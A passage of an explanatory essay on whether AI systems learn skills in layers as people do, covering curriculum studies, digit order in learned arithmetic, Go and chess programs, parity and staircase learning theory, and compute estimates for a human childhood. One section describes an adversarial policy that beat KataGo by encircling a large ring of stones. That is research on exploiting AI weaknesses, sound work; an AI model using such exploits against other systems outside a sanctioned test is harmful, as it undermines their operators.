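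The explanations imply different orders when people often use a result without its foundations. Far more pages use the rule that the derivative of *x*² is 2*x* than derive it from the definition of a derivative. A network that learned in order of usefulness could pick up the rule long before the definition, while calculus courses normally start with the definition. If usefulness sets the order, developers could also bring a rare skill forward by adding examples of it, though they can't change which skills logically depend on others. To find out which skills a network needs before it can learn others, researchers have to withhold some and see what it can still learn.

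### Logic before language

Developers can also try an order that no person has ever followed. Children talk years before they learn formal logic, if they ever learn it. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, reversed that order. They first trained a small network, with 254 million weights, only on formal derivations. It had to produce "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P", for instance. They built longer derivations by working backwards from a conclusion, using 247 such patterns from three branches of logic, and had the network predict each next step. After about 2.5 billion fragments, they discarded the parts of the network tied to logical symbols, kept the rest, and trained the network on about 100 billion fragments of educational web text.

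On 17 of the tasks from Liu's collection, the network that had started with logic reached an average score of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than an otherwise identical network that had started from random weights. At the end of training, it scored 87.4% and the other network scored 77.3%. The gains were clearest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. On a standard test of grammar, all the versions levelled off at about the same score.

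So preparing with 2.5 billion fragments saved 36 billion. The ordinary network still learned most of the same material without the logic, only more slowly and less well, so logic helped but wasn't strictly a prerequisite. The kind of preparation also mattered, much as it does for people. Starting with nested brackets and similar patterns led to a final score of 80.3%, while starting with exercises in sorting lists and combining sets led to 76.8%, slightly below the score with no preparation.

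Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one version of the network reached 80%, and the network is tiny by 2026 standards, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to large models. Still, training a machine in an order that would be absurd in a primary school can work better than training it on language from the start.

### Adding from the left

Addition is the clearest case of a machine with prerequisites of its own. To add 349, 102, 382 and 907 on paper, a pupil adds the units first, writes down 0 and carries 2 to the tens. Each column depends on the carry from the column to its right, so this right-to-left order seems to be part of arithmetic itself.

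In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a million sums of this form and tracked the errors in each digit. The networks mastered the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the researchers wrote the answers with the units first, which should have favoured the pupil's method. The networks behaved as if they were estimating the total and gradually improving the estimate. Their errors formed a bell curve around the right answer, and the curve narrowed during training.

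The order depends on which clues the examples contain. Suppose one of the four numbers ends in 7. If the other three last digits are random, the total is equally likely to end in any digit, so the 7 alone doesn't help predict that digit. But a number that begins with 9 makes a large total more likely, so the network can learn from the leading digits at the start. According to Zhao and colleagues, mastering a higher digit involves working out how much the column below carried, which makes the next digit learnable. For example, if the units column carried nothing, its digits add up to less than ten, so with a 7 among them the total must end in 7, 8 or 9.

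To test whether the lower digits depend on the higher ones, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The other digits were still correct, and a pupil who works from the right would hardly be affected. But after 400,000 training steps, twice the normal run, the network's error rate on most of the lower digits was still about 90%, the same as random guessing. When the answers ran in the usual direction, spoiling the higher digits either prevented the network from learning the lower ones or greatly delayed it.

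This result supports the idea that machines learn in layers, but it also shows that people can be wrong about which layers. The network had a strict prerequisite, but it was the reverse of the human one. The researchers saw the same order in a network ten times larger and in a pretrained version of Pythia with a billion weights, so it was not peculiar to very small networks. On multiplication by a single digit, the network learned in another order, working inwards from both ends of the answer at once.

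### Ladders in Go and material in chess

Game-playing programs allow a comparison with centuries of human teaching. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It played 4.9 million games in about three days. After three hours it was chasing captures greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play took account of influence, territory and which groups of stones could survive. At 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none.

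Most of AlphaGo Zero's progress resembled a human education, only faster, but the DeepMind team noticed an exception, the ladder. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone and the other extends to escape, so the stones zigzag across the board. The chase ends in capture at the edge unless the escaping player already has a stone in the path. Beginners often learn this in their first few lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

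A person reading a ladder in Go sees after three or four moves that the pattern repeats, then glances along the diagonal across the board to check whether anything is in the way. A program that looks ahead move by move may have to follow dozens of moves before the result becomes clear. AlphaGo Zero may also have learned ladders late because reading them was of little use at first. It played only against itself, and a player who can't read ladders is seldom punished by an opponent who can't read them either.

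DeepMind didn't publish the hour at which its program learned ladders, so it isn't known whether the program was already playing at professional level by then. A team at Facebook rebuilt the system, released it in 2018 as ELF OpenGo, and published an analysis in 2019 that partly answers the question. Their program won all twenty of its games against four top professionals, yet the team reported that it never fully mastered ladders. This kind of learner could therefore reach expert play without fully mastering a skill that human beginners are taught.

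In chess, the order looks closer to the human one. AlphaZero, a more general successor, trained at chess for nine hours in the run that DeepMind published in 2018. It played 44 million games and surpassed Stockfish, the leading chess program, after about four hours. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined an AlphaZero network at successive stages of training. They took concepts that Stockfish computes, such as which side has more material or whose king is in danger, and tested whether a simple formula could recover each one from the network's internal activity. If it could, the network held that information in a usable form.

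The network acquired many of these concepts, starting with the basic ones. Early in training, its judgement of a position depended mostly on material, and the values it placed on the pieces moved towards those in beginners' books, where a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. King safety and the mobility of the pieces counted for more later on. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared games by versions from four points in training:

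- After 16,000 steps the network had only a crude sense of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges.
- After 32,000 it valued material well, but misjudged attacks on the king.
- After 64,000 it handled king safety much better.
- After 128,000 it was better still at judging which attacks would succeed.

At the pace of the nine-hour run, these stages correspond to roughly 12, 25, 50 and 100 minutes, or about one, two, four and eight million games.

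AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took other first moves seriously only over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by trying everything and then narrowed its choice. McGrath and his colleagues were also looking for human concepts, so they could find only the ones that AlphaZero shares with people. A related DeepMind project, published in a journal in 2025, searched the network for ideas that are absent from human games. Four grandmasters studied examples of these ideas and all got better at finding the moves, so the network evidently had some expert knowledge that human chess did not teach.

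### Olympiad problems and the time of day

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months later, ClockBench tested leading models on telling the time from pictures of analog clocks, a skill the Common Core introduces in first grade. The best model got about 13% right, compared with about 89% for people.

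Language models have failed other elementary tests. On some problems, once a model had answered correctly, Mishra and colleagues changed a number or added a fact and asked again. Even the strongest models of 2024 made surprising errors on the second question. Zhao and colleagues took 50 word problems about adding several quantities and gave them up to six more clauses of the same kind, such as "his next 4 customers buy 2 DVDs each". All ten open models they tested got worse as the clauses accumulated, often because they left out a quantity or counted one twice. Most of the models in Liu's study never learned to combine translation with reversal, so a model might turn "bonjour" into "hello" but be unable to produce "olleh".

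A machine that fails at an elementary task but does well at advanced ones may have skipped a layer, leaving its advanced skills with weak foundations. If so, the weakness should show up in advanced work that relies on the missing skill, and teaching the skill should fix it. Alternatively, the machine's advanced skills may rest on different layers and may never have depended on the elementary one.

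Clock reading fits neither description very well. No Olympiad problem requires it. The two skills seem connected because schools teach clock reading in first grade, so every child who reaches an Olympiad has already learned it. The gap also narrowed quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best model at about 50%, which is still poor but a large improvement in well under a year.

Spelling words backwards is a better candidate for a skill that machines and people build on different layers. A child learns letters, then words, then perhaps a second language. A language model receives text in fragments that are often whole words, and each fragment reaches the network as a code number that doesn't reveal its letters. The model has to learn spelling from indirect evidence, such as pages that spell words out. Meaning is much easier for it to learn than spelling, because it can use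 the way words occur together. The model learns to translate before it learns to spell, and its ability to translate doesn't depend on spelling.

The lengthened word problems look more like a sign of a weak foundation, since adding nine numbers requires no skill that adding three doesn't. But the decline alone doesn't prove that the models lack the rule, because people also make more mistakes in longer sums. Someone who handles each number correctly 98% of the time will get about 94% of three-number sums right, but only 83% of nine-number sums. The omissions and repetitions are stronger evidence, because Zhao's small networks made similar mistakes when they learned to sort numbers. They sometimes joined the front of one number to the back of another, as if they had learned several partial skills but no procedure for combining them.

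Go has provided the most direct test, because researchers tried to teach a program a basic skill it lacked. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, an open program that plays far better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, although an ordinary amateur can see the threat. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

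KataGo's developers added examples of encircled rings to its training, and in a 2024 follow-up study, researchers tried further rounds of training against attackers and a different network design. These measures helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every version, mostly with variations on the same trick. This suggests that KataGo's problem wasn't just a lack of examples. Its judgement of whether stones are safe works in almost every game that strong players play, but it evidently isn't the general rule that beginners learn, which is to count the empty points next to the group. KataGo became superhuman without that rule and didn't learn it from thousands of examples.

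## Can a learner reach an advanced skill without its prerequisites?

KataGo plays superhuman Go without a rule that beginners learn, but it needed millions of games to reach that level. A cleverer machine might skip much more by working out advanced knowledge directly from a few observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagined such a machine in *That Alien Message* (2008). His critics have objected that a learner may have too little information to reach the answer, or may have enough information but need too much calculation to use it.

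### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's piece is a short story about a world whose average IQ is 140. Its inhabitants notice that the stars are flickering in a code that transmits pictures at one binary digit per second. The first picture takes seven weeks to arrive, and the second comes ten years later. They study each picture for a decade and work out much of the physics of the universe it came from. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny share of the information in his observations. A superintelligence with a webcam, he wrote, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". Acceleration can't be seen in fewer than three frames, because two give only a single speed.

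Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from the fact that a binary digit can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty digits can therefore narrow a million equally likely possibilities down to about one, and a webcam picture contains millions of digits. An ideal learner would consider every hypothesis a computer can express, favour the simpler ones, and discard any that conflict with the data. This ideal, known as Solomonoff induction, requires infinite computing power. Yudkowsky used it as an upper limit and said he would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to it.

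A computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary information, however many digits they have. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples doesn't show this. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The video also fits simpler explanations, such as a constant force from the ground or a camera in an accelerating spaceship. Astronomers found evidence for general relativity only by measuring tiny effects, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

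Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal attacks. He wrote that the machine would have general relativity in mind, perhaps ranked behind Newton's theory, not that it would have good reason to believe it. The accelerating spaceship is close to the thought experiment that led Einstein to the theory, so a machine might think of it very early and then have to wait for evidence. That wait would slow its research, but not its study of subjects that textbooks already cover.

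### "No skipping the line"

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* grants, for the sake of argument, that three frames contain enough information. Its main point is the difference between what data imply and what anyone can calculate from them. Someone who knows that a friend has three siblings, including a brother and a sister, can't work out the sex of the third, because the information is missing. A map of 20 cities, by contrast, contains everything needed to find the shortest round trip, but there are about 60 million billion trips to compare.

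The author argues that every discovery requires a minimum number of calculation steps. If a learner seems to skip some, either the minimum was lower than people thought or someone had already built the results of those steps into the learner. Quick thinking depends on stored results, which the author calls abstractions. For example, a child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the times table and uses it in long multiplication. A learner can pick up only what it can quickly work out from the abstractions it already has, so it can't learn to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply.

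Designers could try to give a machine the right abstractions from the start, but the author argues that these abstractions are also knowledge and have to come from somewhere. For years, engineers who built image-recognition programs designed features by hand, such as edge detectors. Networks that learned their own features later outperformed those programs.

In the comments, one reader asked what "slow" meant, and the author admitted having no exact definition. Another pointed out that multiplication has a speed limit too, yet anyone would expect a 1981 home computer to multiply faster than all of humanity. Readers also cited AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of chess theory in an afternoon. The author replied that playing millions of games is a lot of processing. Both sides have a point, because the program took an enormous number of steps and still finished within hours.

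Another objection was that the human genome, with about three billion letters, fits into less than a gigabyte. A baby inherits little information beyond that, yet toddlers learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. The author hadn't known the figure was so low, and answered that a genome needs a living cell and a mother's body to produce a baby, and that these add information. Even so, the figure suggests that a small amount of built-in information can replace a great deal of learning. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this information, but engineers who found something comparable could copy it into every machine.

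Commenters also doubted that a learner has to follow a single chain of steps. A machine with enough memory could track millions of hypotheses and act on a weighted mixture of them, without settling on a theory of gravity. It could also accept approximate answers. For example, ordinary software can quickly find round trips within a few per cent of the shortest.

Better methods can sometimes even find the exact answer. In 2006, a team that included the mathematician William Cook found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter. The author says that solving the problem for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, which is true if you compare every route. The minimum number of steps depends on the best possible method, and nobody knows what that is for learning physics.

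### Learning at the edge of what is known

Lenat and Feigenbaum had reached a similar view decades earlier, from experience with two programs that Lenat had written (*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, 1987). AM looked for interesting mathematics, starting with 100 simple concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that the programs had too little knowledge. A learner uses what it knows to judge which new ideas are worth keeping, so one that knows little learns slowly. Lenat later wrote in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) that most learning happens "at the fringe of what we already know".

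They inferred that a machine couldn't learn from nothing, so people would have to type in the lower layers. They estimated that this would take just under a million entries and 200 person-years of work, spread over about ten years. Lenat's Cyc project began entering this knowledge in 1984, and in 1989 he predicted that it would be learning mostly on its own by the end of 1994. It wasn't, and people went on adding entries by hand for decades. Meanwhile, language models started with random weights and learned everyday knowledge from text. Learning may well happen at the edge of existing knowledge, but a learner can start with no knowledge if the data contain something simple enough to learn first, such as which words are common.

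### Twenty switches out of a hundred

The parity problem, a puzzle from computer science, shows when a learner needs intermediate steps. A panel has 100 switches, and 20 of them control a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of those 20 are up. The learner sees many random settings of the switches, and whether the lamp was on each time, and has to find the 20.

There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 switches from 100. Each observation rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 80 observations are almost certain to leave only the right one. But a learner that tests sets one at a time, at a billion per second, would need about 17,000 years to try them all. Partial answers don't help. Even if the learner has found 19 of the 20 switches, the missing one is up half the time, so predictions from the 19 are right half the time, no better than chance.

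Now suppose that a dial replaces the lamp. Write z₁ for the position of the first relevant switch, with +1 for up and −1 for down, and so on to z₂₀. The lamp showed only whether the product z₁z₂…z₂₀ was positive or negative. The dial shows a sum that includes every shorter product as well:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂…z₂₀

The learner can now find the switches one at a time. It multiplies each dial reading by the position of one switch and averages the results over many observations. The average is close to 1 for z₁ and close to 0 for the other 99 switches, so the learner can identify z₁ in at most 100 tests. It then multiplies the readings by z₁ and by each remaining switch in turn, and only z₂ gives an average near 1. Finding all 20 takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 tests.

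A different method solves the original lamp puzzle without intermediate steps, so the learner needed them because of its method and not because of the puzzle. Each switch gets an unknown number, 1 if it controls the lamp and 0 if it doesn't. Each observation then gives an equation, because the numbers for the switches that are up add to an odd number if the lamp is on and to an even number if it is off. With slightly more than 100 observations, a computer can find all 20 switches that control the lamp by adding equations together to cancel unknowns, a method called Gaussian elimination. This takes about a million simple operations, and the computer never has a partial answer to confirm.

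However, elimination requires knowing in advance what form the rule takes, and it requires correct observations. If a fifth of the readings are wrong, only about one in five billion batches of 100 readings is free of errors, and the odds get worse as the panel grows. Cryptographers have designed encryption schemes on the assumption that the noisy puzzle has no fast solution. A machine that learns from the internet has noisy data and isn't told what form the rules take.

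### Staircases and leaps

Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps. A network trained this way behaves much more like the learner who averages dial readings than like the one who solves equations.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this in *The staircase property* (2021), using 30 inputs, of which 10 mattered. They trained a network on the product of those ten, and it did no better than chance. They then trained the same design, with the same settings, on a "staircase", a sum whose terms are the first input, the product of the first two, and so on up to the product of all ten. This time the error fell almost to zero, and the network learned the terms in order from shortest to longest. It therefore learned the product of all ten only when easier terms led up to it.

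The team also proved that a simplified kind of network can learn any such staircase efficiently. They noted that this limit applies to ordinary networks that start with random weights. But other researchers have shown that a specially wired network can imitate any efficient learning method, which would include elimination.

Staircases can also have missing steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced a measure called the leap. Arrange the terms of the target in the order that makes learning easiest, and count how many new variables each term adds. The leap is the largest of these numbers. For a target with *d* inputs, they conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as *d* to the power of the leap minus one, or as *d* itself if that is larger. They proved a version of this for one class of targets and a simplified form of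 training. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the conjecture gives:

| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁…z₈ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₁…z₈ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁…z₈ alone | 8 | 100,000,000,000,000 |

In another experiment, a network with 100 inputs was trained on a target whose terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. Its error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network found the next group of variables.

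Learning without a prerequisite is therefore possible but takes more training. In this setting, each extra variable that the network must find at the same time multiplies the required training by about 100, so a machine with a million times more computing power could find three more variables at once. This may be one way machines can skip layers that people can't, but the required training rises so steeply that extra computing power won't take them far.

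Some steps are unnecessary. Suppose the target contains z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₁z₂z₃, but no products of two variables. According to *The merged-staircase property* (2022), a network can learn nearly all targets of this kind about as efficiently as a full staircase. Once it has found the three inputs that matter, it can combine them in one step. The number of layers in a task also depends partly on how one describes it. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same staircase can be described as having many levels, each combining two things, or in principle as having two levels, with the upper one combining all the variables.

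These targets are artificial, and their inputs are independent random digits. In ordinary text, related words tend to appear together, which gives a learner many more partial clues than the lamp puzzle does.

### How shuffled examples can teach in order

A chain of lookups is closer to ordinary reasoning. A reader who learns that John plays quarterback, and that the football game is on Sunday, can tell that John plays on Sunday. The text doesn't say that quarterbacks play football, so the reader must already know it. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies an abstract version of such chains. The learner starts with one of *N* items and looks it up in a table that it must have memorised. It looks up the result in a table printed in the question, then repeats both lookups with the next pair of tables, for *k* steps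 in all.

Suppose every training example requires all *k* steps but shows only the final answer. The researchers proved that a learner which relies on averages over many examples, as gradient descent roughly does, needs a number of examples or calculations that grows exponentially with *k*. In principle, a number of examples roughly proportional to *k* × *N* would contain enough information. This is a proven case of the same gap between what data imply and what a learner can work out from them.

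The task becomes easier to learn if the training also includes chains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and so on up to *k*. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can then learn it from a number of examples that grows only as a fixed power of *k* and *N*. It learns single steps, joins two of them into a double step, joins two double steps into a chain of four, and keeps doubling. To master a chain of 16 steps, it needs to practise only five lengths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and can skip those in between, such as three.

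The guarantee holds whether the lengths arrive in increasing order or all mixed together. A transformer is a stack of processing stages, each working on the output of the one below. Until the stage for single steps has learned something, it treats all possible answers equally, so its output carries no information and the corrections that the next stage receives from different examples cancel out. Once single steps work, examples of double steps start to push the next stage's weights in a consistent direction. The network therefore learns from easy to hard even when the examples are mixed.

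For the proof, Wang and colleagues fixed some of the network's weights in advance to suit the task. They also trained a standard transformer without fixing any weights. It learned four-step chains from 100,000 mixed examples of one, two and four steps, but failed when all its examples had four steps.

Pretraining on shuffled text probably works in a similar way, which would explain why models acquire skills in a fairly stable order. Developers update the weights after each large batch of mixed text. Early in training, a page about eigenvalues can teach a network some common words and grammar, but nothing about eigenvalues. That page doesn't have to be repeated, because later batches contain other pages on the subject, which the network can learn from once it has learned the prerequisites. Textbooks make the steps even smaller by printing intermediate results. Wang and colleagues cite proofs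 that even a transformer with a single processing stage can learn parity efficiently if it is trained to predict the intermediate results as well as the final one.

### Teaching the parts first

Experiments on language models show how much lower skills help in practice. In 2023 Mayee Chen and colleagues presented Skill-It, a method that first builds a graph of skills, with an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs fewer examples of B when part of its training covers A. An arrow means that A helps a model learn B, but the model may still be able to learn B without A. Skill-It then adjusts the mixture of training data as the model improves. The team used it to continue training a model with three billion weights. After one billion fragments of text, the model did better on a standard set of tests than it did after three billion fragments drawn evenly from the available sources.

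Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laying the Foundation First?*, borrowed the idea of prerequisite courses from Gagné's work on learning hierarchies. They tested two open models with seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on school word problems with harder numbers than usual. They trained some versions of the models on pure arithmetic, mixed with a few word problems so that the models wouldn't forget how to solve those. They trained others on word problems whose solutions spelled out each calculation, and a third group on the arithmetic first and the worked solutions afterwards.

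| Training | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word problems | 13.6% | 20.4% |
| Arithmetic drills | 13.8% | 22.5% |
| Worked solutions | 24.7% | 32.7% |
| Drills, then worked solutions | 28.1% | 36.6% |

The drills raised accuracy on the harder multiplications from 23% to 93%. Yet the models' scores on word problems hardly improved, because there they kept writing bare answers instead of using the method they had practised. They had the prerequisite but had not learned to apply it, much as Liu's models could often translate a word and reverse a word without being able to do both in a row.

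The worked solutions alone produced about three quarters of the total gain in both models, so the drills were helpful but not essential. Practice on the higher skill also improved the lower one, raising accuracy on the harder multiplications from 23% to 41%. A model can therefore learn part of a prerequisite while studying the subject that needs it, as the chemistry students did with their mathematics. However, some of the gain may have come simply from the worked solutions teaching the models to write out their steps, which generally makes models calculate more accurately.

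### Does the order of lessons matter?

There is only weak evidence that an easy-to-hard curriculum beats a shuffled one, as it might be expected to if machines learn in layers. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, trained versions of three open models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, arranged from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in shuffled order. They ranked the problems by several measures of difficulty, including the number of reasoning steps and how often the model already got them right.

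No training order was best in every test. When the researchers ranked problems by number of steps, a Llama model scored 60.4% on school word problems after starting with the easy ones, 62.5% after shuffled training and 70.9% after starting with the hard ones. On competition problems, the same model did best after starting with the easy ones, scoring 21.9% against 18.6% for shuffled training. For a Mistral model on the competition problems, shuffled training beat all eight orders based on difficulty. Each test had only 512 problems, so chance can produce differences of several points, and with so many comparisons, a few large differences are likely to arise by chance. The models had also already been pretrained and had presumably met most of the underlying arithmetic, so a good order could help less.

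Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur found much the same in 2021, when they trained image classifiers on thousands of different orderings of the training images. In ordinary conditions, the classifiers did nearly equally well whether they saw easy images first, hard images first or images in random order. Starting with easy images helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

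Cheng's network, which learned logic before language, may not be an exception, because Cheng and colleagues compared it with a network that had studied no formal logic. The benefit may have come from the logic itself and not from its place in the sequence. Reordering the training examples doesn't remove the easy ones, and a network can use them whenever they appear. The transformer that learned lookup chains learned from mixed examples, and failed only when Wang and colleagues left out the shorter chains altogether.

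## How long does a machine take to learn what takes people decades?

A machine that has to learn its layers in order may still get through them quickly, but Cegłowski doubts it. In his talk on Idle Words, he points out that even the smartest person starts life helpless and needs years of contact with the world and other people to become intelligent. He grants that a machine might grow up faster, but events in the real world take seconds or longer, and a machine can't observe them before they happen. He expects the first AI to develop at a human pace because it will have only people to interact with. He adds that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, and concludes that people would have to look after an AI for decades before it could enslave anyone.

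The comparison with animals is weak. A large brain takes years to grow, but engineers can set up a large network with random weights very quickly. Larger networks also tend to need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy, though each example requires more computation. Cegłowski's point about the pace of the world is harder to dismiss.

### Fifty thousand years of medicine

Matthew Graves, who wrote MIRI's reply, calculates that an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has had 100,000 patient visits. He estimates that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) sees about that many people every 3.6 hours. At that rate, a year of NHS records covers about 2,430 such careers, or nearly 50,000 years of practice. Graves gives no source for the rate, but it matches the NHS's long-standing claim to deal with a million patients every 36 hours.

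The sum is right, but a practising doctor can ask another question or try a different drug and see what happens, while a machine reading records can learn only from what other doctors chose to do and write down. If they gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, many of those patients may have died, and the machine could wrongly infer that the drug killed them. Researchers run randomised trials to avoid this mistake, but trials take time.

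Much of the 50,000 years is also repetition, since the millionth sore throat adds little new information. The records are most valuable for rare diseases. If a condition turns up once in a million visits, most doctors will never see it, but a year of NHS records would contain about 240 cases. But one year of records can't show whether a pill prevents heart attacks ten years later.

Graves's other example is AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. He writes that the program had probably played about as many training games as Lee, although it was about two years old and Lee was 33. His estimate of AlphaGo's games is far too low. Someone who played ten games a day from the age of five would have played about 100,000 by 33, and DeepMind reported that AlphaGo played 30 million games against itself for just one part of its training. So the program needed hundreds of times as much experience as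 Lee but got it in much less time.

Practice at Go is easy to speed up because a computer can simulate the whole game. Physical practice is harder to speed up, but many machines can practise at once. In 2016, Google researchers had between 6 and 14 robot arms learn to pick up objects. The arms moved at ordinary speed and made over 800,000 attempts in two months, which would have taken a single arm roughly one to two and a half years.

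Neural networks can pool their experience in a way human students can't. During training, thousands of chips work on different examples, and the program averages their corrections and applies them to one set of weights. But OpenAI researchers showed in 2018 that beyond a certain number of examples per step, extra ones mostly repeat the same correction, so adding chips hardly shortens the training. The network still has to take its steps one after another, and a prerequisite learned in one step can't help it until the next.

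Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), considers something close to Cegłowski's worst case, in which an AI must spend tens of thousands of hours handling objects and chatting with people, and copies of it can't pool what they learn. Even infinitely fast computers wouldn't help then, but 30,000 hours is only about three and a half years for a machine running around the clock. Byrnes also thinks this case is very unlikely. He expects programmers to train such an AI mostly on books, videos and virtual worlds, which they can speed up, with a little real-world practice at the end. Cegłowski himself observes in the same talk that AI succeeds by pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks. A machine can go through recorded data as fast as its chips allow.

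### A childhood's worth of calculation

Growing up may take a great deal of computation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, included this possibility in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world. She called it the lifetime anchor, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes as the amount of computation a human brain does between birth and age 32.

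To estimate it, Cotra needed to know how fast a brain computes. Her colleague Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). His main method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He stresses that the science is far from settled.

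Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ in that time. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1,112,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November, Epoch AI still ranked it as the largest data center in the world. Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At that rate, the data center can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second and would reach 10²⁴ in under eight minutes.

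| Assumed speed of a brain (operations per second) | Total over 32 years | Time for Colossus 2 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 5 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 8 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 13 hours |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 14 years |

Training tends to run at about a third of peak speed, which would triple these times, and developers may not use a whole data center for one training run. The calculation also leaves out the traffic between chips, which can limit speed more than arithmetic does. Byrnes cites an estimate that supercomputers of the mid-2010s could handle roughly a tenth of the traffic needed to simulate a brain in real time. But he points out that most connections in the brain are short, so if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay inside one chip. He calculates that the traffic between chips would then be about a thousandth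 of the amount in that estimate.

Developers already use far more computing than this. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, Grok 4's training used as much computing as 500 human childhoods. Yet even the best models of that year usually misread clocks. Either the brain computes much faster than 10¹⁵ operations per second, or it learns by a much better method, or both.

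Cotra had expected machines to be less efficient. She multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, to get 10²⁷, and even then gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons was that if 10²⁴ operations were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative AI already, since that much computing cost only about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes replies that nobody could have built it, because nobody knows the brain's learning method. He suspects that a machine using that method would need fewer operations than Carlsmith's figure implies. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, and simulating nerve cells may be just as inefficient. His argument depends on the brain's method being quite unlike that of today's networks, which he assumes for the sake of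 discussion but doesn't fully believe.

Computing power therefore gives little reason to expect a decades-long education, unless the brain is close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Half a billion words against eleven trillion

Language models need much more text than people do. Researchers commonly estimate that a child hears between two and seven million words a year. At the top of that range, a 32-year-old has heard about 220 million. Reading for two hours a day for twenty years, at 250 words a minute, adds about 220 million more. Even a very well-read adult has therefore heard and read fewer than half a billion words.

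DeepSeek-V3, an open model that a Chinese company released in December 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion fragments of text. That is equivalent to about 11 trillion English words, roughly 25,000 times as many as a well-read adult has encountered. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read them all.

Breadth explains part of the gap, because the model was learning dozens of languages and thousands of subjects and the adult was not, but it can't explain all of it. Li's LittleLearner network learned mostly elementary-school material, yet it was trained on about 900 times as many words as an eleven-year-old has heard, even if the child heard seven million a year. It still did poorly on some basic division.

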